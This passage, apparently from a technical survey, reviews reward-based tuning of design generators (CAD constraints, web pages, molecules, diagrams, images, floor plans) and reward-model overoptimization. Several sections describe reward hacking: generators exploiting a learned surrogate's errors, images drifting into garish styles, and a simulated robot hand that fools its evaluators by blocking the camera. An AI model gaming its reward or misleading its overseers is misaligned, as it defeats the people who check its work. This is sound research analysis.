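| Expert iteration | 71.7% | 64.1% | 72.6% | 62.8% |
| ReMax | 79.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | 91.6% | 81.5% | 83.4% | 34.0% |
| RLOO | 93.1% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 32.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 93% includes sketches that the constraints distorted. The share of sketches that were both fully constrained and stable still rose from 8.5% to 83.6%. Casey and colleagues attribute the better results of RLOO and GRPO to feedback on new attempts throughout training, while DPO and expert iteration generated their training data in only two rounds.

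Running the solver on several attempts and keeping one that passes would not have been enough, because Vitruvion succeeded at least once in eight attempts on only a fifth of the sketches. More attempts hardly help the RLOO version, because its outputs are mostly the same.

The stability test is coarse, and the researchers found visibly distorted sketches that had passed it. A fully constrained sketch can also miss the designer's intent. A rule that puts the hole 20 mm from the plate's left edge fixes its position as fully as a rule that centres it, so both earn the same reward, but only the second keeps the hole central when the plate gets wider. Casey and colleagues describe full constraint as a necessary first step and leave human preferences to future work.

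### The real test or a learned copy

One pass through the training data took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, about half of it spent converting the output and running the solver. A neural network that predicts the solver's result would be faster, and Casey and colleagues tried one with PPO. The predicted score rose steadily while the actual share of fully constrained curves fell. The generator had begun to produce combinations of constraints that were absent from the network's training data, and the network's predictions for them were wrong.

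*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with circuit boards. Selecting among random edits to a design with a learned copy of the simulator gave an average error of 0.326, no better than the 0.322 for an existing diffusion model. Selecting with the real simulator reduced the error to 0.282. The copy was still useful for suggesting edits, and selecting among its suggestions with the real simulator gave an error of 0.261.

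An exact test can also fail as a reward. When Casey and colleagues trained with PPO, using the real solver's result on the complete set of constraints as the reward, successes were so rare that training collapsed. Blocking invalid constraints in advance worsened learning for all their reinforcement learning algorithms, perhaps because the generator no longer learned from its mistakes.

Physics simulators can supply the same kind of feedback. *DSO* uses a simulator to label which generated 3D objects would stay upright under gravity, then tunes the generator on those labels so that it produces stable objects without running a simulator each time.

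### Pages that someone has to click

A web page has no solver that can confirm it works, so *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests to train AesCoder, a generator of web pages and charts. A rule-based checker reads the page's HTML for syntax errors. GPT-5 scores a screenshot of the full page out of 100, with 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for structure. An agent built on GPT-4o then lists the most important controls, tries up to three of them, and awards a point for each one that responds correctly. The reward is

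$$R = 0.1\,r_{\text{syntax}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{screenshot}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{clicks}}$$

A page that passes the syntax check gets a syntax reward of 1. The screenshot score is rescaled from −1 to 1, so 81 out of 100 becomes 0.62. A page that fails the syntax check gets −1 overall and skips the other two tests.

Xiao and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO to two small open models. They tested the tuned models on OpenDesign, a set of 840 web page requests that they compiled.

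| Generator | Screenshot score | Successful interactions per page |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 73.3 | 0.67 |
| – after supervised fine-tuning | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| – after GRPO (AesCoder-4B) | 81.9 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| – after supervised fine-tuning | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| – after GRPO (AesCoder-7B) | 81.2 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.1 | 0.92 |
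| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 81.0 | 1.37 |

The fine-tuning rows use the baseline from a separate comparison in the paper, and that baseline appears to be the generator at that stage. If so, imitation produced nearly all of the larger model's gain in appearance. For the smaller model, imitation improved how the pages looked but not how well they worked, and only GRPO raised the number of successful interactions.

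Another version of the smaller model trained on scores that GPT-5 gave after reading only the page's code, without a screenshot or any clicking. It scored 79.0 for the screenshot and 0.71 for interactions. Because this version lacked both the screenshot and the clicking, it doesn't show how much each contributed. A further experiment varied their weights. With no weight on clicks, the model scored 80.5 and 0.63. With a weight of 0.9 on clicks and none on the screenshot, it scored 78.9 and 0.91. Each setting had only one short training run, so the intermediate weights are hard to tell apart, but the results at the two extremes suggest that a team could give function much more weight and lose very little in appearance.

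The specialisation had a price. On LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming, the smaller model's score fell from 32.5 to 19.0.

### One family of judges

This project used OpenAI's models at nearly every stage. GPT-4o wrote the requests for web pages. GPT-5 and a large Qwen model each wrote a page for every request, and GPT-5 chose which of the two to keep as a training example. GPT-5 and GPT-4o supplied most of the reward and also scored the final test. If GPT-5 is biased towards glowing gradients, for example, the training examples will contain more of them, and pages that use them will receive higher rewards and count as improvements in the final test. The prompt for GPT-5 specifies modern, professional design, which may encourage this.

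Xiao and colleagues checked for this problem by having a Qwen model rescore the screenshots. It ranked AesCoder-4B and ten other models in the same order as GPT-5 did. This makes it less likely that AesCoder merely learned GPT-5's quirks, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was only 0.2 points under Qwen's scoring. Qwen isn't fully independent of AesCoder, since both AesCoder models started from Qwen models and some of their training pages came from a Qwen model.

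OpenDesign's ranking of ten existing models was almost identical to that of Design Arena, a website where the public votes on generated pages, with a correlation of 0.98. However, none of these models had trained on the judge's scores, and a judge that ranks such models well can still overrate one that has. Ranking whole models, which differ widely, is also easier than choosing between two pages for the same request. GPT-5 was only slightly better than chance at predicting individual designers' choices between phone screens.

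Direct votes on AesCoder's pages are better evidence. Ten professors and graduate students compared its pages with those of other models on 100 requests. AesCoder won more than 55% of comparisons with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, and close to half against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The raters' votes confirm that a small generator can match much larger 2025 models on this task. But the raters did not compare AesCoder before and after GRPO, so the evidence that the reward helped comes from the same models that supplied the reward.

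### How a broken page can win

Xiao and colleagues report a case that shows the weakness of a weighted sum. Asked for a website to record daily spending, the generator produced a polished page whose "Add Record" button did nothing. GPT-5 gave the screenshot 81 points. The clicking agent awarded one point because the date picker worked, and one point converts to a click reward of 0. The total was 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.596, a good score for a page that can't record spending. The researchers present the case as an argument for testing interaction, but if the click reward also has a maximum of 1, a perfect click score would have added only 0.1.

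We can use the checkout screen to compare other ways of combining the scores. Suppose version A scores 0.92 for looks and nine of its ten controls work, but "Pay" doesn't. Version B scores 0.78 for looks, and everything on it works.

| Rule for the reward | A: handsome, "Pay" is dead | B: plain, everything works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × looks + 0.2 × share of controls that work | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| the lower of looks and share of controls | 0.90 | 0.78 |
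| looks, but 0 if "Pay" fails | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 + looks if "Pay" works, otherwise the share of controls | 0.90 | 1.78 |

The weighted sum prefers the broken page, so GRPO would make pages like it more probable.

Taking the lower score stops a design from making up for a bad fault in one respect by excelling in another. *ReCAD* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a generator that writes CAD programs from a description or a picture. One score measures how much the generated solid overlaps with a reference solid, and the other measures how similar the two look when rendered. A part therefore can't earn a high reward by looking right from one angle if its proportions are wrong. The average Chamfer distance to the reference, multiplied by 1,000, was 156 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 180 after reinforcement learning alone. The full method, which used both and also gave the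 generator hints on hard examples, reduced it to 72. But this reward needs a reference solid and checks only the part's shape, so a bracket that matches the reference can still be too weak.

In the checkout example, the lower score still picks the wrong page, because counting controls gives "Pay" no more weight than a footer link. A hard gate on the essential action fixes this, but the gate has to test the right thing. Because two sections shared an ID in the code, AesCoder's only gate, the syntax check, gave −1 to a personal website that looked normal. Browsers usually tolerate duplicate IDs, so this fault matters less than a dead "Add Record" button, which a user can't work around.

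If every page in a group fails a gate, all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. The last rule in the table avoids this by giving a failed page partial credit that is always less than the reward for a page that passes. Casey and colleagues' reward also gives partial credit for each curve and point that the constraints fix.

A gate also magnifies the mistakes of an unreliable test. Xiao and colleagues limited the agent to three controls because such agents often fail. If the agent clicks in the wrong place, a gate would reject a working page, whereas a test with a weight of 0.1 would lower the reward only slightly. A sensible compromise is to gate only on tests that rarely err, such as a compiler, a solver or a short script that presses "Pay" and checks for an order confirmation, and to keep the less reliable ones in the weighted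 sum.

When requirements conflict, no formula can give the best balance in advance. *e-SimFT* (Cheong, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) studies gear trains, where an engineer may want an exact speed ratio, a low cost and a small volume, but no design may be best at all three. The engineer therefore needs a Pareto front, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A weighted sum would settle the trade-off before the engineer had seen any options.

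Cheong and colleagues tune a separate version of the generator for each requirement. For a requirement that the generator already handles, such as the speed ratio, they fine-tune it on designs that meet the target exactly according to a simulator. They argue that near misses would only harm a generator that had previously seen only exact solutions. Cost and volume are new requirements for the generator, so it can learn even from imperfect designs. For cost, the simulator compares two designs, labels the cheaper one as preferred, and sets the cost limit in the prompt halfway between them, so that only one design meets it. The researchers then train the generator on these pairs with DPO, or use PPO to train it directly on the simulator's score.

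To build the front, they adapt a method from classical optimisation that improves one requirement while holding the others to fixed limits, then repeats this with different limits. They report that this produces better fronts than methods for balancing several goals in language models.

### Chemists choose among the survivors

Drug designers have long used rules to discard hopeless candidates before people choose among the rest. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) followed this order when building their scoring model in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*. They started from a public database and removed molecules that were too large or too small, scored badly on a standard measure of drug-likeness, or broke too many simple rules for oral drugs. After a first trial, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules contained well-known toxic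 groups, so the researchers added Novartis's own filters for problematic groups. This left about 1.8 million molecules.

Over several months, 35 chemists at Novartis chose between two molecules more than 5,000 times. They answered a deliberately vague question about which one they would follow up early in a project. In the two trial rounds, agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for groups. When the same chemist saw a pair again, consistency was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, so some of the disagreement comes from chemists not repeating their own choices.

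A small neural network learned a score for each molecule with the Bradley–Terry model, except that a lower score is better. Its ability to predict choices rose from 0.60 after 1,000 pairs to 0.74 after 5,000, where 0.5 is guessing, and was still rising. The score correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with every standard computed property. Some molecules that had passed all the filters also scored poorly, for reasons such as an awkward mix of flexibility and complexity that would be hard to write down as a rule. Preferences therefore seem to provide information that the rules don't.

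Choung and colleagues then used the score to steer a generator that writes molecules as text. The results looked reasonable to them, but when they pushed the score past the range it had covered in training, the generator produced strange molecules, some of them invalid. They report no blind comparison by chemists and no laboratory tests. A good score doesn't mean that a molecule binds to its target or can be made, since the chemists had only seen drawings.

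Other projects combine chemists' feedback with predictions of measurable properties. In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (2022), the chemist names the properties that matter, existing models predict them, and the chemist's reactions to generated molecules determine how each property counts towards the reward. The tests used a simulated chemist. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (2024) uses expert feedback to correct the property predictors. This suits new targets with few laboratory results, where a generator could otherwise exploit a predictor's errors. *Metis* is an interface for collecting such feedback, motivated by the observation that many experts struggle to express what they know as a formula.

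Both kinds of score leave out a lot. *The Chemical Imitation Game* points out that an experienced chemist also asks whether a molecule is affordable to make, whether the body will break it down too fast, and whether it is new enough to patent. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) concluded that generative models had yet to show clear and consistent value in real drug discovery.

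### Can checks replace people?

The case for replacing people is strongest for tasks with explicit rules. In *Codified collaboration*, Haddad and Seibel (2026) studied functional structures, the diagrams engineers draw before choosing parts. For a coffee grinder, the diagram shows how beans and electricity enter, what happens to them, and how ground coffee, heat and noise leave. Each step belongs to one of five types with fixed connections. For example, an "add" step must have two inputs and one output.

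Haddad and Seibel turned these rules into a program that rewards a readable, connected diagram, penalises every broken rule, and adds a bonus if there are no errors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on this reward with GRPO. The only labelled examples in this training were four worked diagrams in the prompt. The 250 updates took about 29 seconds each, or roughly two hours in total, on one GPU. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model on 257 correct diagrams. Twelve graduate engineers then rated diagrams for ten products from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each diagram.

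| Source of the diagrams | Error-free | Completeness | Logic | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 4% | – | – | – |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 3.06 | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| Llama, checked rewards | 100% | 3.13 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.67 |
| Engineering students | – | 3.40 | 3.27 | 2.76 |

Feedback from the program produced more correct diagrams than the labelled examples did, and the raters also found them more logical. Haddad and Seibel conclude that such feedback can replace human annotation where explicit rules govern the design. A program is also consistent, and engineers can inspect and change its rules. People still supply the expertise, but they write it once as code instead of making thousands of judgements.

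The raters scored GPT-4o's diagrams at least as high as the error-free ones on all three questions, although GPT-4o had produced an error-free diagram only 16% of the time. That figure comes from an earlier system built on GPT-4o, so the rated diagrams may have differed slightly. Still, the comparison suggests that the rules cover only part of what engineers value. For example, the program can check that an "add" step has two inputs, but it can't detect that a diagram leaves out the step that grinds the beans.

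As the reward rose, the diagrams for 50 products also grew more alike, with a correlation of −0.90 between reward and a measure of structural variety. A waffle maker and a convection oven ended up with similar layouts. The size of the loss is unclear. The paper reports a loss of more than 3.5 bits, which would leave less than a tenth of the original variety, but its reported rate adds up to only about one bit over 250 updates, which would leave about half. Casey and colleagues found a similar effect in sketches, where the share of distinct attempts fell from 65% to 32% with RLOO.

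A pass/fail check doesn't have to cause this. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, designs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so only the failures should become rarer. But Haddad and Seibel's reward also grows with the size of the diagram, so some valid diagrams score higher than others. Training from samples can also keep reinforcing whichever valid solution the generator produces first. In the Autodesk experiment, expert iteration kept 63% of attempts distinct but had a lower success rate.

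How much this matters depends on how the engineer uses the output. Someone who wants constraints for a finished sketch may need only one good set. Engineers draw functional structures partly to compare alternatives, so a generator that always returns the same layout is much less useful, even if the layout is correct. Haddad and Seibel propose, but have not yet tested, an additional reward for diagrams that differ from others in the same batch.

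## When the score rises and the designs get worse

A reward model is less dependable than a compiler or solver, which applies the same rule to every design. The reward model learned from designs that people compared, so its scores are reliable only for designs like those. Tuning moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, including designs that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

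Part of the problem is that tuning favors screens with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose each checkout screen's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Screens that score two points above average are then only one point better on average, so tuning improves the screens half as much as it raises their scores. The problem is worse when the policy produces screens unlike any that designers compared, such as one filled by an order total in enormous type, because the score can then rise as the screen gets worse.

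### A law from text models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline on text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then tuned a language model on the smaller models' scores and used the large model to check the "true" reward during tuning.

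The true reward rose and then fell. With PPO and no KL penalty, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which are illustrative values and not measurements.

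| Distance d | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The smaller model's score rose throughout, so the training curve did not show that the designs were getting worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the example, lowering $b$ to 0.4 would move the peak to 4.5 and raise the gain there to 1.79.

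Best-of-n sampling followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - bd)$. Its KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 32 screens gives a $d$ of only about 1.6. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for a similar improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. That threshold probably doesn't apply to a project that starts from a scorer such as UIClip, which has already learned something about screens.

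### What later work changed

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the same formula fitted DPO and similar methods. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

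Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If $K$ is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model learned from the comparisons, and moving further doesn't help when $M$ is small. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 15%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 12%.

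To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes between them. A straight line explained only 57%. They selected or reweighted answers that an untuned model had already written, rather than training a policy.

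If the rule holds for design, a team with a few hundred judgements should tune lightly, and doubling that number would allow only slightly more tuning. It is far from certain that the rule does hold, because all three studies used text and had a model as the judge.

### Oversaturated, overworked and off the brief

In image generation, the damage is often easy to see. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on scores from HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With another scorer, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style instead.

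The researchers blame GRPO's normalisation, which magnifies tiny differences when all the images in a group score nearly the same. HPSv2's scores were closer together, and tuning on it went wrong sooner. In their tests, comparing images in pairs instead of scoring each one separately preserved FLUX's original style.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned another open generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards. Tuning on HPS produced garish colours. Tuning on an object detector, which rewarded pictures for containing the requested objects, produced plain scenes with those objects in the middle. Bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other appeared with every reward.

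To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. HPS gave the image without the fault the higher score in 53% of pairs, and an aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. ImageReward was the best of eight existing scorers, at 68%. Tuning can't remove a fault that the scorer doesn't detect, and may well make it more common.

Despite these faults, tuning with HPS raised the generator's realism score on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, from 0.36 to 0.45. A generator can improve on average and still pick up a new fault that would make a designer reject its work at once.

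Tuning can also make images more polished but less faithful to the brief. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), common reward models overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people in the centre of the picture. In its example, an image from a generator tuned on HPSv3 had good surface quality but got details of the prompt and the structure wrong.

Another possible cause is that some prompts have lower maximum scores than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier methods pushed the scores for every prompt towards the same constant despite these differences. A minimalist icon may never score as high as a detailed scene, however good it is, so the generator can raise the icon's score only by adding detail it shouldn't have.

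These experiments mostly used general pictures, and none measured lettering or layout on real posters. The risk may be greater there, because existing scorers did little better than guessing on graphic design in the *TASTE* test.

### Losing variety

A generator can also become less useful because its designs are too similar, even if each one is good. A reward model that scores one screen at a time won't penalize a generator for giving every shop the same attractive checkout screen.

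This can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. The earlier 55–45 vote for dark screens corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, tuning multiplies the odds of a dark screen by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the untuned generator produces equal numbers of dark and light screens, 55% come out dark after tuning with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.05$, 98% do, and nearly half the users get a look they didn't want.

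Pooled comparisons also work against designs that a minority loves. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two options. One is always worth 1. The other is worth 10, but people recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at 0. The first wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth much more on average. For the same reason, an unusual poster that a few people adore and most find slightly odd will lose to a bland one.

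*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of FLUX.1-dev's images before and after tuning. The team wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, art styles, layouts or tones, and calculated how much of that range appeared in the images. Higher numbers are better in every column.

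| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, rewarded by HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, rewarded by HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, rewarded by HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, rewarded by HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

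Flow-GRPO achieved the highest preference score but lost three-quarters of its style coverage. It also did worse on GenEval's test of whether images contain the requested objects. The prompts specified a variety of styles, so losing that variety is also a failure to follow instructions. Some tuned versions produced their usual look when the prompt specified black and white.

The table doesn't show how much ten images for the same prompt would differ, which matters to a designer who wants alternatives for one brief. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked this variety during training. Standard DPO produced less varied images than the paper's own method, and the gap widened as training went on.

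Tuning doesn't always narrow the output, as the more varied layouts from AesthetiQ's DPO stage showed.

### Why AI-made web pages look alike

It is tempting to blame preference tuning for the sameness of AI-made websites, but the evidence doesn't allow that yet.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built for 73 different businesses, including taco trucks, a veterinary clinic and an industrial contractor. The assignment recommended Lovable, a service that builds websites from a conversation, and rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". The researchers measured how similar the homepages looked and calculated a Vendi score of about 12, which means the 73 sites had roughly as much variety as 12 completely different designs. Half of the sites used the Inter font.

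The study had no comparison group of sites built without AI, so we can't tell whether twelve is low. The students also shared a teacher, examples and a marking scheme. Boussioux and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the model, the platform, web conventions and the assignment. They also cite earlier research that found websites growing more alike after 2007, long before these tools existed, partly because of shared code libraries and the demands of mobile screens.

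Prompts and habits of use clearly contribute. Nine students recorded themselves at work, and only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgements about the pages concerned originality. The model and platform determined whatever the students left open. But a more specific prompt doesn't always help. In an example from Shin and colleagues, models produced a minimalist layout for a Japanese website, with an explanation that cited cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information.

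The experiment in *Mine, Sample, Render* is more informative because it changed the instructions but not the model. Screenshots of ten pages that GPT-5.5 wrote for the same prompt had an average Vendi score of 2.4. Adding design attributes sampled from a collection of existing pages raised the score to 4.1. GPT-5.5 can therefore produce more variety than it normally does, which means its training, whatever that involved, hadn't removed the ability.

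Some of the sameness seems to come from pretraining. Anthropic attributes the purple gradients to it but reports no experiment that would rule out preference tuning as a cause. For images, *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) found that variety collapses in pretrained flow models and traced the collapse to the models' internal features.

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would have to give the same prompts to one web generator before and after tuning. Chen and colleagues did this for images, but none of these website studies did. Tuning may well make web pages more alike, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

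### Holding the policy back

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the reference model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is more favourable to the penalty. Training with it stayed stable at a learning rate that destabilised an alternative method, which rewards randomness in the output instead of closeness to the reference model. On one model, the alternative over-optimised quickly unless the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth or less.

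With a strong penalty, the generator keeps more of its old faults, including any sameness it started with. Finding a good strength also takes several training runs. Chen and colleagues complain that Flow-GRPO's penalty needs trial and error and slows training.

Early stopping takes no extra computing, but it doesn't raise the best design quality that training reaches. The team also has to know when to stop, and it can't judge that from the reward model's scores. Casper and colleagues note that over-optimisation is hard to detect without human labels on the kinds of output the policy is now producing. At the 12 seconds per ranking that Apple's designers needed, a check of 100 comparisons between designs from the current and untuned generators would take 20 minutes. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a gradual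 decline.

### Improving the reward

Adding a second reward model helps if the two make different mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' table, adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 tripled Flow-GRPO's style coverage and restored most of the lost GenEval score. It also lowered the preference score, and style coverage was still below the untuned generator's. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector and still got oversaturated pictures. Every added scorer takes computing time and needs a weight, and DanceGRPO's results were sensitive to those weights.

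A scorer aimed at one known fault can bring more benefit for the effort. Hong and colleagues used about 200 images, with and without structural faults, to refine a prompt that has a small vision-language model check pictures for unrealistic artifacts. This scorer picked the image without faults in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS during tuning raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. A team making product photographs would probably accept the lower aesthetic score, but a team making fantasy posters might not.

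Fresh judgements deal with the cause more directly, because people compare the designs that the policy has started to produce and a new reward model learns from their choices. If a total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of

$$b\,d \log k$$

In the illustrative example, one long run to $d = 7.4$ gains nothing, while four shorter runs over the same total distance gain 5.1. The gain of 5.1 is surely too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

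Four rounds of rankings, each as large as Apple's, would take nearly 15 hours of designers' time, with a training run between rounds. New comparisons also can't correct every error. Casper and colleagues note that features with underestimated rewards gradually disappear from the output. If the first reward model scored light screens too low and the policy has stopped making them, designers never get the chance to prefer one.

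### Rewarding variety

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) observes that most researchers working on these algorithms have tried to make training more efficient and overlooked the loss of variety. Several newer methods address this problem directly.

D²-Align, the method in the last row of Chen and colleagues' table, corrects a bias in the reward model. That model, HPSv2.1, works like CLIP and tends to overrate glossy pictures. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of such a picture. They train a small correction to the prompt's numerical representation, rather than choosing words by hand, and keep the generator frozen during this step. They then tune the generator with the corrected score.

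The result had the same HPSv2.1 and GenEval scores as Flow-GRPO with two rewards, but almost twice the style coverage. So D²-Align probably didn't keep its variety merely by tuning less. But the same team designed the method and the variety benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The method also adds a training stage, and the correction took about 2,000 steps to become reliable.

Another approach adds variety during generation, without changing the generator's weights. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, OSCAR, which varies a picture in directions that should not affect its quality. OSCAR increased variety by 9 to 43% without reducing how well the pictures matched their prompts.

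All these methods depend on how someone defines variety. A reward for different colours will produce the same checkout page in ten colours. Sampling attributes from existing designs, as in *Mine, Sample, Render*, gives more control over what varies, but the team needs a suitable collection and has to analyse it first.

### When the judgements themselves are the limit

Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so their law covers only a scorer's failure to match its judge. They acknowledge that human judges can also fail to choose what they want. Casper and colleagues make this a central objection to RLHF. They separate the problems that better methods could solve, including the loss of variety, from fundamental ones that would remain in any version of RLHF, including several limits of human feedback.

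People can't judge difficult work reliably, even with plenty of time. In one study, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. People can also be misled, and training then rewards whatever misleads them. A simulated robot hand, for example, learned to move between the camera and an object because from that angle it looked as if it was grasping the object. In design, a checkout screen could win comparisons because it looks trustworthy, even though a pre-ticked box adds insurance to the order. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the reward model better at predicting the same mistaken judgments.

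Casper and colleagues also argue that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, because the majority's preferences win wherever people disagree. They concede that the line they draw between solvable and fundamental problems isn't sharp. They want developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, and they don't recommend abandoning it.

The objection still applies when a model replaces the human judges. *Institutional AI* (2026) extends it to every method based on preferences, including Constitutional AI, and concludes that developers must either accept limits on what such methods can achieve or find alternatives. Programmatic checks are a partial alternative for design. A script can find the pre-ticked box no matter how trustworthy the screen looks, but only if someone thought to test for it.

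The importance of the objection depends on what the judges are asked to decide. Nobody can be badly wrong about whether they like a poster's colours, so approval is a reasonable target there. But judges may approve of something harmful when they assess accessibility, safety or honest pricing, which makes approval a poor target for those qualities.

For taste, the problem is that people want different things. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) endorses this criticism and describes growing research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent different values instead of averaging them into one target. Some of that research treats disagreement between judges as information to keep. Letting each user choose among several designs serves the same purpose, but only if the tuned generator can still make both dark and light screens.

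## Judging the tuned generator, with floor plans as a worked case

Training raises the reward model's score whether or not the designs improve, so a team needs other evidence that tuning worked. In *FloorPlan-LLaMa*, Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator of home floor plans and judged it with FID, the reward model and a panel of outside evaluators. FID got worse, but the reward model and the evaluators rated the tuned plans higher.

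### From architects' marks to a tuned generator

Yin and colleagues collected marks for 24,000 floor plans. Of these, 14,000 came from RPLAN, a public collection of residential plans. The other 10,000 came from five generators, 2,000 from each, including the one the team was going to tune, so the marks also covered faults typical of generated plans.

Five experts in architectural design gave each plan three marks from 1 to 10. The mark for function covered the number, use and arrangement of the rooms. The mark for circulation covered how people move through the home, for example whether the main bedroom is away from the public areas. The overall mark combined these two with the expert's own preference. The researchers averaged the experts' marks.

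The team recruited 32 experts, trained them and disqualified those who failed a consistency standard. Twenty-five gave marks, four reviewed 30% of the marks, and plans with large discrepancies went back for new marks. This makes the data cleaner but also removes some honest disagreement, so architects in general would probably agree less than these marks suggest.

Augmentation then expanded the data to 120,000 pairs of ratings, apparently by drawing the same plans in different styles. The paper describes all of these as professionally evaluated samples, but experts marked only 24,000 plans. The extra examples may make the reward model less sensitive to drawing style, but they contain no new judgements.

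The reward model starts from CLIP and learns from pairs of plans. It takes a plan, its description, and the name of a criterion, and a filter keeps only the words in the description relevant to that criterion. One model can therefore produce all three scores.

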